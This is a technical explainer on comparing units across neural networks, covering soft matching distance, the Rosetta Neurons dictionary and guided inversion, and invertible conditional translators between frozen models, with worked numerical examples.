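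| Layer | Channels | Units with no match above 0.5 | Prediction loss, no penalty | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% | 0.170 | 0.162 |
| 2 | 256 | 37% | 0.372 | 0.337 |
| 3 | 384 | 63% | 0.434 | 0.383 |
| 4 | 384 | 92% | 0.478 | 0.423 |
| 5 | 256 | 75% | 0.484 | 0.436 |

In the fourth layer, only about 31 of 384 units had a partner above 0.5. The fifth layer did somewhat better, so matches did not become steadily rarer with depth.

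The strongest penalty leaves little room for any prediction, so its losses serve as a baseline. They were between 0.477 and 0.517 in every layer. The first layer's loss of 0.170 is well below that range, but the fourth layer's 0.478 is barely below the 0.488 it had under the strongest penalty.

The table also suggests that the fitting was partly responsible. In every layer, a mild penalty gave a lower loss than no penalty, although the unpenalised map could have used the same weights. Either the unpenalised map overfitted or training did not find the best weights.

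The results are clearer in the first two layers. The sparse maps, which used only a few units for each prediction, had losses of 0.235 and 0.392, somewhat above the lowest in the table. Li and colleagues concluded that these layers mix *local* codes, where a single unit carries a feature, with slightly *distributed* ones, where a few units share it. A fully distributed code would have needed units across the whole layer.

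The grouping procedure started with the prediction weights and repeatedly joined the two units, or groups of units, with the strongest connection. Most of the smallest groups contained one unit from each network. Some larger groups had four units from each, which suggests that those units span similar four-dimensional subspaces.

They also tried *spectral clustering*, which treats correlations as links in a graph and divides the graph into groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. As they had suspected, the numbers could be uneven: one second-layer group had four units from the first network and three from the second, all responding to green objects.

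All four networks had the same architecture and training data, which made matching fairly easy. The shared architecture also gave them layers of equal size, which one-to-one assignment requires and networks with different designs rarely have.

### Matching layers of unequal size

Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, extend one-to-one assignment by allowing a unit to divide its match among several partners. Suppose layer A has $N_A$ units and layer B has $N_B$. Each unit in A has $1/N_A$ of some material to send, and each unit in B must receive $1/N_B$. The amounts sent form a table $P$, and the score is the highest average correlation that any valid table can achieve:

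$$s=\max_P\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,\rho_{ij},\qquad \sum_jP_{ij}=\frac1{N_A},\quad \sum_iP_{ij}=\frac1{N_B},\quad P_{ij}\ge0.$$

This is a problem in *optimal transport*, the mathematics of moving material at the lowest cost. For an example, remove a3 from the earlier table, leaving two units in A and three in B. Each A unit sends 1/2, and each B unit receives 1/3. The best plan is:

| | b1 | b2 | b3 | Total sent |
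|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| a2 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Total received | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The score is

$$\tfrac16(0.90)+\tfrac13(0.85)+\tfrac16(0.88)+\tfrac13(0.15)=0.63.$$

Units a1 and a2 share b1 equally. Unit b2 goes entirely to a1, its only good partner. Unit b3 has no good partner but must still receive its full share, which lowers the score. If the two layers have the same number of units, splitting can't improve the score, and the method reduces to one-to-one assignment. On the full three-by-three table, the score is 2.03/3, or about 0.68.

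Semi-matching gives a much higher score for the two-by-three example when it starts from A. Units a1 and a2 both pair with b1, for an average of 0.89, and b3 has no effect. Khosla and Williams show that semi-matching favours wide layers. Suppose layers X and Y have three units each and nothing in common, while layer Z has six units, which are copies of all the units in X and Y. Semi-matching gives 1 from X to Z and from Y to Z, but 0 between X and Y. Anyone who used Z as a reference might wrongly conclude that X and Y are alike. Soft matching gives 0.5 for X and Z, and for Y and Z, because half of Z's units have no counterpart in the layer it is compared with.

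The same problem affects a simpler extension of one-to-one assignment, which gives every unit in the smaller layer its own partner and leaves the extra units in the larger layer unmatched. Adding units to the larger layer can never lower the score.

Soft matching can also give a distance. When each unit's activations have mean zero and length 1, the squared distance between two units is $2-2\rho$. The soft matching distance is therefore $d=\sqrt{2-2s}$, or 0.86 in the example above. It is the same in both directions and satisfies the *triangle inequality*, meaning the distance from X to Y is never greater than the distance from X to Z plus the distance from Z to Y. This makes it safer to compare many networks through a common reference.

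Khosla and Williams used the score to test whether individual units matter. They gradually rotated the axes of a layer from one network towards random ones and compared it with a layer from another network at each step. If the networks shared only their overall geometry, which rotation preserves, the original axes should match no better than random ones.

Instead, the score fell steadily as the rotation increased. This happened in both early and late layers of two copies of ResNet20, an image classifier, trained from different random starts. It also happened between ResNet20 and VGG16, which has a different architecture, and between networks trained on different image collections. Units in these networks therefore line up better than randomly chosen directions would. But the test averages over a whole layer, so a few very good matches and many slightly good ones could produce similar scores.

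Soft matching takes more computation than a search for mutual nearest neighbours. For layers of $n$ units, its running time grows roughly as $n^3\log n$, so doubling the width makes it take a little over eight times as long, compared with four times for mutual nearest neighbours.

### Later changes to the pairing rules

A soft matching plan can also be used to predict one layer from another. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) uses the plan to blend one layer's units, then correlates each blend with the corresponding unit in the other layer. In the two-by-three example, the prediction for b1 is an equal blend of a1 and a2, which have correlations of 0.90 and 0.88 with b1. If a1 and a2 have a correlation of 0.65 with each other and all three units have equal variance, the blend has a correlation of 0.98 with b1. This kind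 of score counts features shared among several units, so it isn't directly comparable with Khosla and Williams's average over pairs.

Neither version allows a unit to go unmatched. *Partial optimal transport* could fix this by moving only a chosen share of the material. *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) describes it as a general mathematical tool rather than a method for neurons. If we require only two-thirds of the material in the example to move, b3 receives nothing, and the average correlation of what does move rises from 0.63 to 0.87. Someone still has to choose the share, which affects the result much as a correlation threshold would.

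Longon and colleagues kept the soft matching rule but applied it to features that sparse autoencoders had extracted from each network, instead of to neurons. This addresses mixed units directly but requires training another model on each network.

Another difficulty is deciding which layers to compare. The layers of a 12-layer network don't naturally correspond to those of a 48-layer network, and choosing the best partner for each layer separately can use the same layer many times. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) applies transport at two levels at once, matching units within each pair of layers and dividing each layer's match among the layers of the other network. This produces one balanced plan for both networks, even if they differ in depth.

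## Mining Rosetta neurons from a collection of vision models

In *Rosetta Neurons*, Amil Dravid, Yossi Gandelsman, Alexei Efros and Assaf Shocher applied mutual nearest neighbours to models that differ in architecture, task and type of supervision. They named the matching units after the Rosetta Stone, whose parallel texts let scholars decipher Egyptian hieroglyphs. Their search produced a dictionary of matched units, which they then used in experiments to make and edit pictures.

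### The models

The search covers five discriminative models and three kinds of generator.

| Model | Type | Training images | What it learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Convolutional | ImageNet | Predict class labels |
| DINO-ResNet50 | Convolutional | ImageNet | Give matching outputs for different views of an image |
| DINO-ViT | Transformer | ImageNet | The same, with another architecture |
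| MAE | Transformer | ImageNet | Fill in hidden patches |
| CLIP-ResNet50 | Convolutional | WebImageText | Relate images to captions |
| BigGAN | Generator | ImageNet | Generate images of many classes |
| StyleGAN-XL | Generator | ImageNet | Generate images of many classes |
| StyleGAN2 | Generator | LSUN cats or LSUN horses (two separate copies) | Generate images of one kind of animal |

Many of these models share an architecture or training data. Three of the five discriminative models are ResNet-50s and the other two are base-sized vision transformers. Four of the five were trained on ImageNet, as were BigGAN and StyleGAN-XL. The paper suggests that models learn certain concepts because the natural world contains them, but models trained on the same photographs could also learn the habits of the people who took them. Matches between CLIP and StyleGAN2 are therefore the best evidence for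 the paper's suggestion, since those two models differ in both training images and task.

### From pairs to a dictionary

The procedure for one generator goes as follows:

1. Generate 1,600 images from random latent vectors, recording the generator's activations, and run all five discriminative models on the images.
2. For each discriminative model, correlate all its units with all the generator's units and keep the mutual nearest neighbours at K = 5.
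3. Join the five lists through the generator. Each entry contains one generator unit and one partner from each discriminative model.
4. Match the generator to itself, and merge entries whose generator units are mutual nearest neighbours of each other.
5. Look at each merged group's activation maps on several images to work out what they have in common.

If $B(G,D_i)$ is the list of pairs between the generator $G$ and discriminative model $D_i$, the third step produces

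$$R=\{(j,k_1,\dots,k_m)\;:\;(j,k_i)\in B(G,D_i)\ \text{for every } i\}.$$

For a small made-up example, take three generator units and two discriminative models, D and E.

| Generator unit | Partners in D | Partners in E | Joined entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | d4, d7 | e5 | (g1, d4, e5), (g1, d7, e5) |
| g2 | d4 | e5, e8 | (g2, d4, e5), (g2, d4, e8) |
| g3 | d2 | none | none |

Unit g3 drops out because it has no partner in E, however well it matches d2. If g1 and g2 also match each other in the fourth step, the four remaining entries become a single concept.

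The merging matters because a generator unit can have up to five partners in each of five models, which allows $5^5=3{,}125$ entries for one unit. It makes more sense to count concepts after merging, and the researchers typically found around 50 for each dataset or class.

Merging can also go too far. The rule combines two entries if their generator units match, so a chain of matches can connect units that don't match each other. For example, if a nose unit matches a muzzle unit, and the muzzle unit matches a unit for the whole face, all three end up in one concept, even when the nose and face units aren't among each other's five nearest neighbours.

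Joining through the generator excludes concepts that only four of the five discriminative models share, as well as concepts that all five have but the generator spreads across many units. The dictionary is therefore best understood as a list of concepts that individual generator units represent and that every other model in the collection also has a unit for.

One dictionary covers the ImageNet class for tench, a freshwater fish. Its concepts include the fish, contours, shading and skin tone, as well as a person's head, hand and shirt, presumably because many photographs of tench show an angler holding one. An earlier method, Network Dissection, compares units' activation maps with labelled regions of images, so it can only find concepts that someone has labelled. The Rosetta procedure needs no labels, so it can find shading as easily as a hand. But it doesn't name the concepts it finds,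 and people chose descriptions such as "hand" and "shading" after looking at the maps.

For the cat generator, *Rosetta Neurons* lists the layer and number of each matching unit for four concepts. One of the concepts is the colour red. Its units are:

- unit 9 in layer 9 of StyleGAN2
- units 46, 655 and 297 in layers 1, 2 and 2 of the three convolutional networks
- units 131 and 2949 in layers 0 and 1 of the two transformers

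The unit numbers are unrelated, as we would expect from permutation symmetry, but the layers are more informative. In the transformers, red is in the first two layers, while the other three concepts are in layers 6 to 11. In the generator the order is reversed, with red in layer 9 and the others in layers 5 and 6. This makes sense because the layers closest to the pixels come last in a generator and first in a discriminative model, so red is close to the pixels in both. Four examples are too few to establish a general pattern, but they show why the search has to compare units across different layers.

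### What a shared partner guarantees

Each entry in the dictionary groups six units, one from the generator and five from the discriminative models. The procedure compares each discriminative unit only with the generator unit. Two units can both correlate well with a third without correlating well with each other, so the five discriminative units in an entry do not necessarily match one another.

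The essay *when is correlation transitive* proves how low the correlation between them can be. Rescale the units so that each has mean 0 and variance 1. Let $Y$ be the generator unit, and let $X$ and $Z$ be its partners in two discriminative models, with correlations $a$ and $b$ to $Y$. Each partner can then be split into a part that follows $Y$ and a part that doesn't:

$$X=aY+\sqrt{1-a^2}\,H,\qquad Z=bY+\sqrt{1-b^2}\,K.$$

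Here $H$ and $K$ have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with $Y$. If we multiply the two expressions and take the average, the terms containing $YH$ and $YK$ vanish, which leaves

$$\rho(X,Z)=ab+\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}\;\rho(H,K).$$

The correlation between $H$ and $K$ can be anything from −1 to 1, so the lowest possible value is

$$\rho(X,Z)\ \ge\ ab-\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}.$$

If both partners have a correlation of 0.8 with the generator unit, their correlation with each other can be as low as $0.64-0.36=0.28$.

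For example, suppose the generator unit ($Y$) responds to dogs' faces. Its partner in one model ($X$) responds more strongly to faces with dark fur, and its partner in another model ($Z$) responds more strongly to faces with light fur. If $H$ measures how dark the fur is, with $X=0.8Y+0.6H$ and $Z=0.8Y-0.6H$, then the correlation between $X$ and $Z$ is 0.28, so the two partners match each other poorly even though each is a reasonable match for the generator unit.

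The guarantee gets weaker quickly as the correlations fall:

| Correlation of each partner with the generator unit | Lowest possible correlation between the partners | Correlation if $H$ and $K$ are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | −0.02 | 0.49 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

Below about 0.71, the bound doesn't even guarantee a positive correlation. The Rosetta procedure sets no minimum correlation, and the paper doesn't report the correlations of the pairs it found, so we can't tell how many entries have a useful guarantee.

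The last column is probably a better guide to a typical case than the lower bound. The essay shows that $ab$ is the average result if the three units point in random directions, apart from their given correlations with $Y$. Real units could exceed this average. For example, two discriminative models might both respond to details of a nose that the generator unit doesn't, which would make $H$ and $K$ positively correlated.

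The discriminative models all accept the same images, so a researcher could easily check this by correlating the partners directly, then discard entries in which any pair correlates poorly. The joining rule doesn't include this check.

### Turning activations back into pictures

Every match includes a generator unit, so the researchers could use the matches to make images, a method they call *guided inversion*. Inverting a generator means finding a latent vector $z$ that makes it produce a given image. In guided inversion, they look for a $z$ that makes the generator's matched units reproduce the activation maps of their partners.

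First, a discriminative model processes the input picture $I$, and the program records the maps of its matched units. The program then adjusts $z$ by gradient descent, leaving both networks unchanged, to solve

$$\min_z\;\bigl[-L_{\text{act}}(z,I)+\alpha L_{\text{reg}}(z)\bigr].$$

The second term penalises large values in $z$. The first rewards agreement between the maps:

$$L_{\text{act}}(z,I)=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(j,k)\in B}\;\sum_x\frac{(G^j_x-\bar G^j)(D^k_x-\bar D^k)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(G^j)\,\mathrm{var}(D^k)}}.$$

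$B$ is the list of matched pairs, $G^j_x$ is the activation of generator unit $j$ at position $x$, and $D^k_x$ is the activation of its matched unit $k$ at the same position. The averages and variances are computed over all the images used in the search, while the sum over $x$ covers only the current image.

It matters that the averages come from the whole set. Suppose a pair of units responds to noses, and each map has only four positions. Measured in standard deviations from the average, a map is 2.5 where there is a nose and −0.5 elsewhere. If there is no nose in the picture, it is −0.5 everywhere. The pair's contribution to the score is then:

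| Target picture | Generator draws nose at top left | Generator draws nose at bottom right | Generator draws no nose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nose at bottom right | −2.0 | 7.0 | −0.5 |
| No nose | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

If the target has a nose at the bottom right, the generator scores highest by drawing the nose there, and if the target has no nose, by leaving it out. In the paper's images, matched parts moved into alignment, and objects appeared or disappeared. Centring each map on its own average instead would have given a blank target map a score of zero whatever the generator drew, so the method couldn't have removed anything.

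As printed, this score has no upper limit. A generator unit that responds twice as strongly as its partner gets a higher score than one that reproduces the map exactly. Only the penalty on $z$ and the range of activations the generator can produce limit this exaggeration.

The researchers used guided inversion for several purposes, including to see what a single match represents. For this, they optimised for one pair of units, starting from several random latent vectors. The resulting pictures vary in everything except what the unit responds to. They showed that the concept of red was about the colour and not about hats, which the original activation maps had left unclear.

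They also inverted pictures that the generator could never have produced. The StyleGAN2 trained on cats turned photographs of dogs into cats in the same poses. With sketches and cartoons, it similarly preserved the picture's layout and the animal's pose. This works because the objective compares activation maps rather than pixels, so the output doesn't need to match the input's colours or textures.

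The cats in dogs' poses are good evidence that at least some matches hold outside the images used to find them. The search for matches used only generated images of cats, but the discriminative units still located the ears and noses of real dogs well enough to set the pose. However, the objective averages over many pairs, and a few good matches for contours and ears could set a pose even if many others were wrong.

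The paper describes this as translation between models. Unlike the trained translators of Rombach and colleagues, guided inversion has to search for a new $z$ for every picture, which took up to five minutes on one A100 GPU. But it needs no training beyond that of the original models, and it shows where in the picture each concept occurs.

### The inversion test

The paper's only numerical test of the matches asks whether they help StyleGAN-XL reproduce real photographs. The researchers used 5,000 images from ImageNet's validation set, five for each class. Their baseline searched for a $z$ using only a *perceptual loss*, which compares the generated picture with the original by means of another network's activations. They then added the score for matched units:

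$$\min_z\;\bigl[L_{\text{rec}}(G(z),I)+\alpha L_{\text{reg}}(z)-\beta L_{\text{act}}(z,I)\bigr],\qquad \alpha=0.1,\ \beta=1,$$

where $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the perceptual loss.

They measured the results in three ways. PSNR measures pixel errors on a logarithmic scale. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS is a perceptual distance, so lower values are better.

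| Objective | PSNR (higher is better) | SSIM (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual loss only | 13.99 | 0.340 | 0.48 |
| With DINO-ResNet50 matches | 15.06 | 0.360 | 0.45 |
| With CLIP matches | 15.20 | 0.362 | 0.44 |
| With matches across all five models | 15.42 | 0.365 | 0.46 |

All three sets of matches improved all three measures. Using all five models gave the best PSNR and SSIM, while CLIP alone gave the best LPIPS. The increase in PSNR from 13.99 to 15.42 corresponds to a mean squared error about 28% lower. But even with all five models, the reproductions were far from exact, with a typical pixel error of about 17% of the full brightness range, compared with about 20% for the baseline.

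The improvement in LPIPS is surprising because the baseline already minimised a perceptual loss, and adding a second objective would normally make the first harder to minimise. The baseline probably often got stuck at a poor solution. *Rosetta Neurons* suggests that the matched units guide the early layers of the generator and constrain the layout of the image, which makes it easier to find a good $z$.

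If so, the test shows that the matched maps contain useful information about layout. It doesn't show that both units in every pair represent the same concept, or that the matches have to be particularly good. Two loosely related units, such as one for dogs and one for anything in the foreground, could also guide where the generator places the dog. Repeating the test with weaker pairs, such as each unit's twentieth-best partner, would help show how much match quality matters, but the researchers report no such comparison.

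### Editing pictures through matched units

The researchers also used the matches to edit generated pictures. They took the maps of the generator's matched units, changed them by hand, and searched for a $z$ that produced the changed maps. The search took 500 steps. They made four kinds of edit:

- **Shifting:** They moved every map in the same direction and filled the gap with zeros. The distance depended on the size of the map, with a 4 × 4 map moving by one position and an 8 × 8 map by two.
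- **Zooming in:** They doubled the size of each map by interpolation and kept the centre.
- **Copying an object:** They made one copy of each map shifted to the left and another shifted to the right, then joined the left half of the first to the right half of the second. Starting the search from a random $z$ worked better here than starting from the original.
- **Removing or adding an object:** They picked one or two units by eye and lowered or raised their activations. To remove an object, they set its map to the map's lowest value everywhere.

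The first three edits worked with both StyleGAN2 and BigGAN, in each case using units that *Rosetta Neurons* had matched to DINO-ResNet50. By changing single units, the researchers emptied a glass of beer, reduced the water in a fountain, took the food off a plate and added crema to an espresso.

They also edited a high-resolution photograph of a real face, using a StyleGAN3 model trained on faces. Matching the model to DINO-ViT with 1,000 images took 45 minutes. Fitting the generator to the photograph took 160 seconds, and the edit took 18 seconds.

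These edits are impressive, but they provide less evidence about the matches than they seem to. The discriminative model only helps choose the units. The original and edited maps both come from the generator, so an edit can succeed even if the unit's partner in DINO-ResNet50 responds to something else. A fair comparison would apply the same edits to generator units that have no match. If those edits worked just as well, the results would be evidence about generators, not about shared units. The paper doesn't include this comparison, and it shows examples of the edits without measuring how often they succeed.

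The edits also don't prove that a unit makes the object it responds to appear. A direct test would overwrite only that unit's activation. The researchers tried this, but it produced visible artefacts in large generators trained on varied images. They changed $z$ instead, which can affect every unit in the generator. When the beer disappears, we know that low activation in the chosen unit accompanies an empty glass, but another unit that changed at the same time might have removed the beer.

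### Limits of the 2023 search

*Rosetta Neurons* reports three limitations: its method can't match two generators directly, it failed on the diffusion models of the time, and correlation can produce spurious matches.

When a discriminative model links two generators, the correlation bound doesn't apply. The bound requires all the correlations to come from the same inputs, but here one comes from the first generator's images and the other from the second's, so even two correlations of 0.95 wouldn't guarantee anything about how the generators' units relate.

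In 2026, Dravid and colleagues matched one-step diffusion models from three families (Pixel Mean Flow, Sana and Flux). Their success fits the idea that noisy intermediate images caused the 2023 failure, but the comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because the later study also used different architectures and about 30 times as many images.

In one example of a spurious match, the units respond where a dog's tongue would normally be, although the tongue isn't visible.

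The paper also leaves out two numbers that would help readers judge its results. One is the number of matches expected by chance. The researchers ran no null test and relied on the mutual rule to remove noise. They cite a result from template matching that two points are most likely to be mutual nearest neighbours if they come from the same distribution. This justifies preferring mutual neighbours to one-sided ones, but we can't infer from it how many mutual neighbours would turn up between unrelated networks.

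The share of all units that have a match is also missing. Fifty concepts are few compared with the 36,864 MLP hidden units in a base-sized vision transformer, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because a concept can include several units and each dictionary covers only one class or dataset. Without a count of the distinct units across all the dictionaries, the 2023 results show that matching units exist but not how common they are.

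## Training an invertible translator between two networks

Guided inversion runs a new search for every picture, whereas the translator that Rombach and colleagues train handles each new input in a single pass. The models it connects stay frozen, meaning their weights don't change.

Because the translator works on whole vectors, it tests how well one representation predicts another, not whether their units match.

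### One source, many targets

Many pictures fit the sentence "a brown dog on grass", but a function of the source representation $z_\Phi$ alone can return only one target representation $z_\Theta$.

Rombach and colleagues therefore give the translator the residual $v$ as a second input, and draw it at random:

$$z_\Theta=\tau(v\mid z_\Phi),\qquad v\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

Each coordinate of $v$ is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Drawing a new $v$ gives a new target for the same source.

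If we hold the source fixed, the translator maps residuals to targets one to one, so we can also run it backwards:

$$v=\tau^{-1}(z_\Theta\mid z_\Phi).$$

The translator is invertible in the sense that running it backwards on a target and its source returns the residual. It does not return the source from the target alone, so going from pictures to sentences would require training another translator with the roles swapped. One of the conference reviewers of the paper by Rombach and colleagues suggested adding an experiment on translation in both directions.

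### A one-dimensional translator

Suppose each representation is a single number. The source $a$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and the target is

$$b=0.8a+0.6\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is standard normal noise, independent of $a$. The target also has variance 1, since $0.64+0.36=1$, and its correlation with the source is 0.8.

A translator trained on many pairs should learn $\tau(v\mid a)=0.8a+0.6v$. It then returns these targets:

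| Source | $v=-1$ | $v=0$ | $v=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a=1$ | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| $a=-1$ | −1.4 | −0.8 | −0.2 |

When run backwards, it computes $v=(b-0.8a)/0.6$. A target of 1.4 has a residual of 1 if the source is 1, but 3.67 if the source is −1. The target alone doesn't determine the source. If $a$ is normally distributed, the sources compatible with a target of 0.8 have mean 0.64 and variance 0.36.

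A deterministic predictor that minimises squared error would return the mean, $0.8a$. Its predictions have a variance of 0.64, which is 64% of the target's variance. In an image model, the missing 36% might distinguish one brown dog from another. The translator restores this variance by adding noise of the right size, although it can't determine which noise value produced a particular target.

### The training objective

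During training, the translator runs backwards. It takes a target and its source and computes the residual. Training adjusts the translator's weights so that the residuals look like draws from the standard normal distribution, whatever the source.

The objective comes from the *change of variables* formula, which relates the probability density of a target to the density of its residual. Let $q$ be the standard normal density, and let $J$ be the Jacobian matrix, which lists how much each coordinate of $v$ changes when each coordinate of $z_\Theta$ changes. Then the translator assigns the target a density of

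$$p_\tau(z_\Theta\mid z_\Phi)=q(v)\,|\det J|,\qquad J=\frac{\partial v}{\partial z_\Theta}.$$

The determinant measures how much the map stretches a small region. In the one-dimensional example, an interval of targets 0.06 wide becomes an interval of residuals 0.1 wide, so the stretching factor is $1/0.6\approx1.67$. With $a=1$ and $b=1.4$, the residual is 1, the normal density there is 0.242, and the target's density is $0.242\times1.67=0.40$.

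Training makes the observed targets as probable as possible, which means minimising

$$\mathcal L(\tau)=\mathbb E\bigl[-\log q(v)-\log|\det J|\bigr]=\mathbb E\Bigl[\tfrac12\|v\|^2-\log|\det J|\Bigr]+\text{constant}.$$

*Guided Image Generation with Conditional Invertible Neural Networks* (Ardizzone, Lüth and colleagues, 2019), which introduced this type of network, uses the same loss. The squared term pulls residuals towards zero and, on its own, would reward squeezing every target into the same tiny region. The determinant term penalises squeezing, and the two terms balance when the residuals have the right spread.

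The main text of the 2020 paper omits the logarithm before the determinant, while its appendix includes it. Omitting it changes the result of training. Suppose the translator has learned the correct mean and only needs to choose a scale $c$ in $v=(b-0.8a)/c$. The correct loss is $0.18/c^2+\log c$, which is lowest at $c=0.6$. Without the logarithm, the loss would be $0.18/c^2-1/c$, which is lowest at $c=0.36$, so the translator would add too little noise when producing targets.

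Ardizzone and colleagues argue that this loss makes it nearly impossible for the network to miss a whole group of training examples, a common failure in GANs called mode collapse. If the network gives some targets a very low probability, their residuals are far from zero and add a large penalty. A residual of 5 adds 12.5 to the loss, compared with 0.5 for a residual of 1.

### Keeping source information out of the residual

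When someone uses the translator, they draw the residual $v$ independently of the source. This works only if the residual is also independent of the source in the training data. Otherwise the translator will receive combinations of source and residual that did not occur in training.

The loss encourages independence, and we can show this using the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb E_p\!\left[\log\frac{p}{q}\right].$$

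It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. By the change of variables formula, the true density of the residual for a given source is $p(v\mid z_\Phi)=p(z_\Theta\mid z_\Phi)/|\det J|$. Substituting this into the divergence from the standard normal and averaging over sources gives

$$\mathbb E_{z_\Phi}\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(v\mid z_\Phi)\,\|\,q(v)\bigr)=\mathcal L(\tau)-H(z_\Theta\mid z_\Phi).$$

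The entropy $H(z_\Theta\mid z_\Phi)$ measures how uncertain the target remains once we know the source. It depends only on the frozen networks and the data, so training the translator can't change it. Minimising the loss therefore minimises the average divergence.

That divergence has two parts. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, give a short derivation, which in this notation becomes

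$$\mathbb E_{z_\Phi}\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(v\mid z_\Phi)\,\|\,q(v)\bigr)=I(v;z_\Phi)+\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(v)\,\|\,q(v)\bigr).$$

The term $I(v;z_\Phi)$ is the mutual information between the residual and the source, and the last term measures how far the overall distribution of the residuals is from standard normal. Since the last term can't be negative, the average divergence is an upper bound on the mutual information, and the two are equal if the overall distribution is standard normal. The translator uses this bound to limit how much the residual retains about the source, just as *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (2016) uses it to limit how much a representation retains about its input.

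Here are three possible translators for the one-dimensional example, assuming a normally distributed source. The losses leave out the constant, and all values use natural logarithms.

| Residual computed by the translator | Loss | Information shared with the source | Mismatch with standard normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v=b$ | 0.500 | 0.511 | 0 |
| $v=b-0.8a$ | 0.180 | 0 | 0.191 |
| $v=(b-0.8a)/0.6$ | −0.011 | 0 | 0 |

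In each row, the last two columns add up to the loss minus its lowest possible value. The translator in the top row doesn't use the source. Its residuals are perfectly normal, and when run forwards it produces targets with exactly the right overall distribution, but they are unrelated to the source. The middle translator removes all the source information but gets the scale wrong.

For real networks, nobody knows the entropy $H(z_\Theta\mid z_\Phi)$, so we can't determine from the loss alone how much source information is left in the residual. We can still compare two translators trained on the same pair of networks, because the unknown entropy cancels when we subtract one loss from the other.

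### A layer that can run backwards

An ordinary layer is unsuitable for the translator because it may discard information. For example, ReLU turns both −1 and −5 into 0. An ordinary layer can also make training slow, because training needs a determinant for every example, and the standard methods take time proportional to $d^3$ for a general $d \times d$ matrix.

The *affine coupling layer* solves both problems. Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016), in *Density estimation using Real NVP*, describe a layer that splits its input into two parts, leaves one part alone, and uses it to decide how to scale and shift the other. Ardizzone and colleagues made the scale and shift depend on a conditioning input as well, which here is the source representation. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the two parts of the input, the output is

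$$w_1=u_1,\qquad w_2=u_2\odot\exp\bigl(s(u_1,z_\Phi)\bigr)+t(u_1,z_\Phi),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $s$ and $t$ are ordinary neural networks. To undo the layer, copy $w_1$ back to $u_1$, compute the same scale and shift again, and solve for the other part:

$$u_2=\bigl(w_2-t(u_1,z_\Phi)\bigr)\odot\exp\bigl(-s(u_1,z_\Phi)\bigr).$$

The exponential is always positive, so this never involves dividing by zero.

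For example, suppose the source is $z_\Phi=1$ and the input is $(u_1,u_2)=(2,3)$. Let the scaling factor be $\exp(s)=2^{z_\Phi}=2$ and the shift be $t=u_1^2+z_\Phi=5$. The output is then $(2,\;3\cdot2+5)=(2,11)$. To recover the input, we recompute the factor and shift from the source and the unchanged 2, and get $(11-5)/2=3$.

The shift is not an invertible function of $u_1$, because 2 and −2 both give 5. The layer can still be inverted, because it only ever computes $t$ in the forward direction. But inverting it correctly requires the right source. With a source of 0, the factor would be 1 and the shift would be 4, so inverting the same output would give 7 instead of 3.

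The determinant is simple because $u_2$ has no effect on $w_1$. The Jacobian matrix of the layer is

$$\frac{\partial w}{\partial u}=\begin{pmatrix}I&0\\[2pt]\ast&\mathrm{diag}(\exp(s))\end{pmatrix},$$

where the asterisk can be arbitrarily complicated. The determinant of such a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries, so its logarithm is just the sum of the entries of $s$. In the small example it is $\log2$. The source adds no rows or columns to the matrix because it stays fixed while the layer transforms its input.

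*The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) describes a coupling layer as giving up full mixing of its inputs in exchange for an exact inverse and a determinant that is easy to compute. Half the coordinates pass through each layer unchanged, so researchers stack many layers and change which coordinates stay fixed. Dinh and colleagues alternate between the two halves. Ardizzone and colleagues update both halves in turn within each block, then mix the coordinates with a fixed random rotation before the next block. The stack is still invertible because we can undo the blocks in reverse order, and the logarithm of its determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the blocks' determinants.

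The one-dimensional translator is the simplest possible coupling layer. It has no unchanged part, its scaling factor is 0.6, and its shift is $0.8a$.

The source only affects $s$ and $t$, which the translator never inverts, so the source can have any size and can pass through an ordinary network first. The target has to pass through invertible layers, which can't change its number of coordinates. The residual therefore always has as many coordinates as the target, even if the source determines nearly everything about the target.

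### Two complications

The objective has no minimum when the source predicts the target perfectly. If the noise in the one-dimensional example had standard deviation $\sigma$ instead of 0.6, the lowest possible loss would be $\tfrac12+\log\sigma$, which falls without limit as $\sigma$ approaches zero. There would therefore be no best translator between two networks that differ only in the order of their units, because shrinking the noise further would always lower the loss.

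Adding a small amount of noise to the targets sets a limit. Ardizzone and colleagues add noise to their training images, mainly to smooth out the steps between pixel values. They also restrict each entry of $s$ to between −1.9 and 1.9, so one scaling step cannot shrink a coordinate below about 15% of its size. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found noise essential in *STARFlow*, a much larger image generator with a similar training objective. In a comparison between networks, however, the noise also hides any differences smaller than itself.

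The meaning of the residual can also change from one source to another. The loss requires the residuals to be standard normal for every source, but a standard normal distribution in two or more dimensions is unchanged by rotation, so the translator could rotate the residual differently for each source without changing its loss. The first coordinate might then control the picture's brightness when the source is a dog and the animal's size when the source is a cat.

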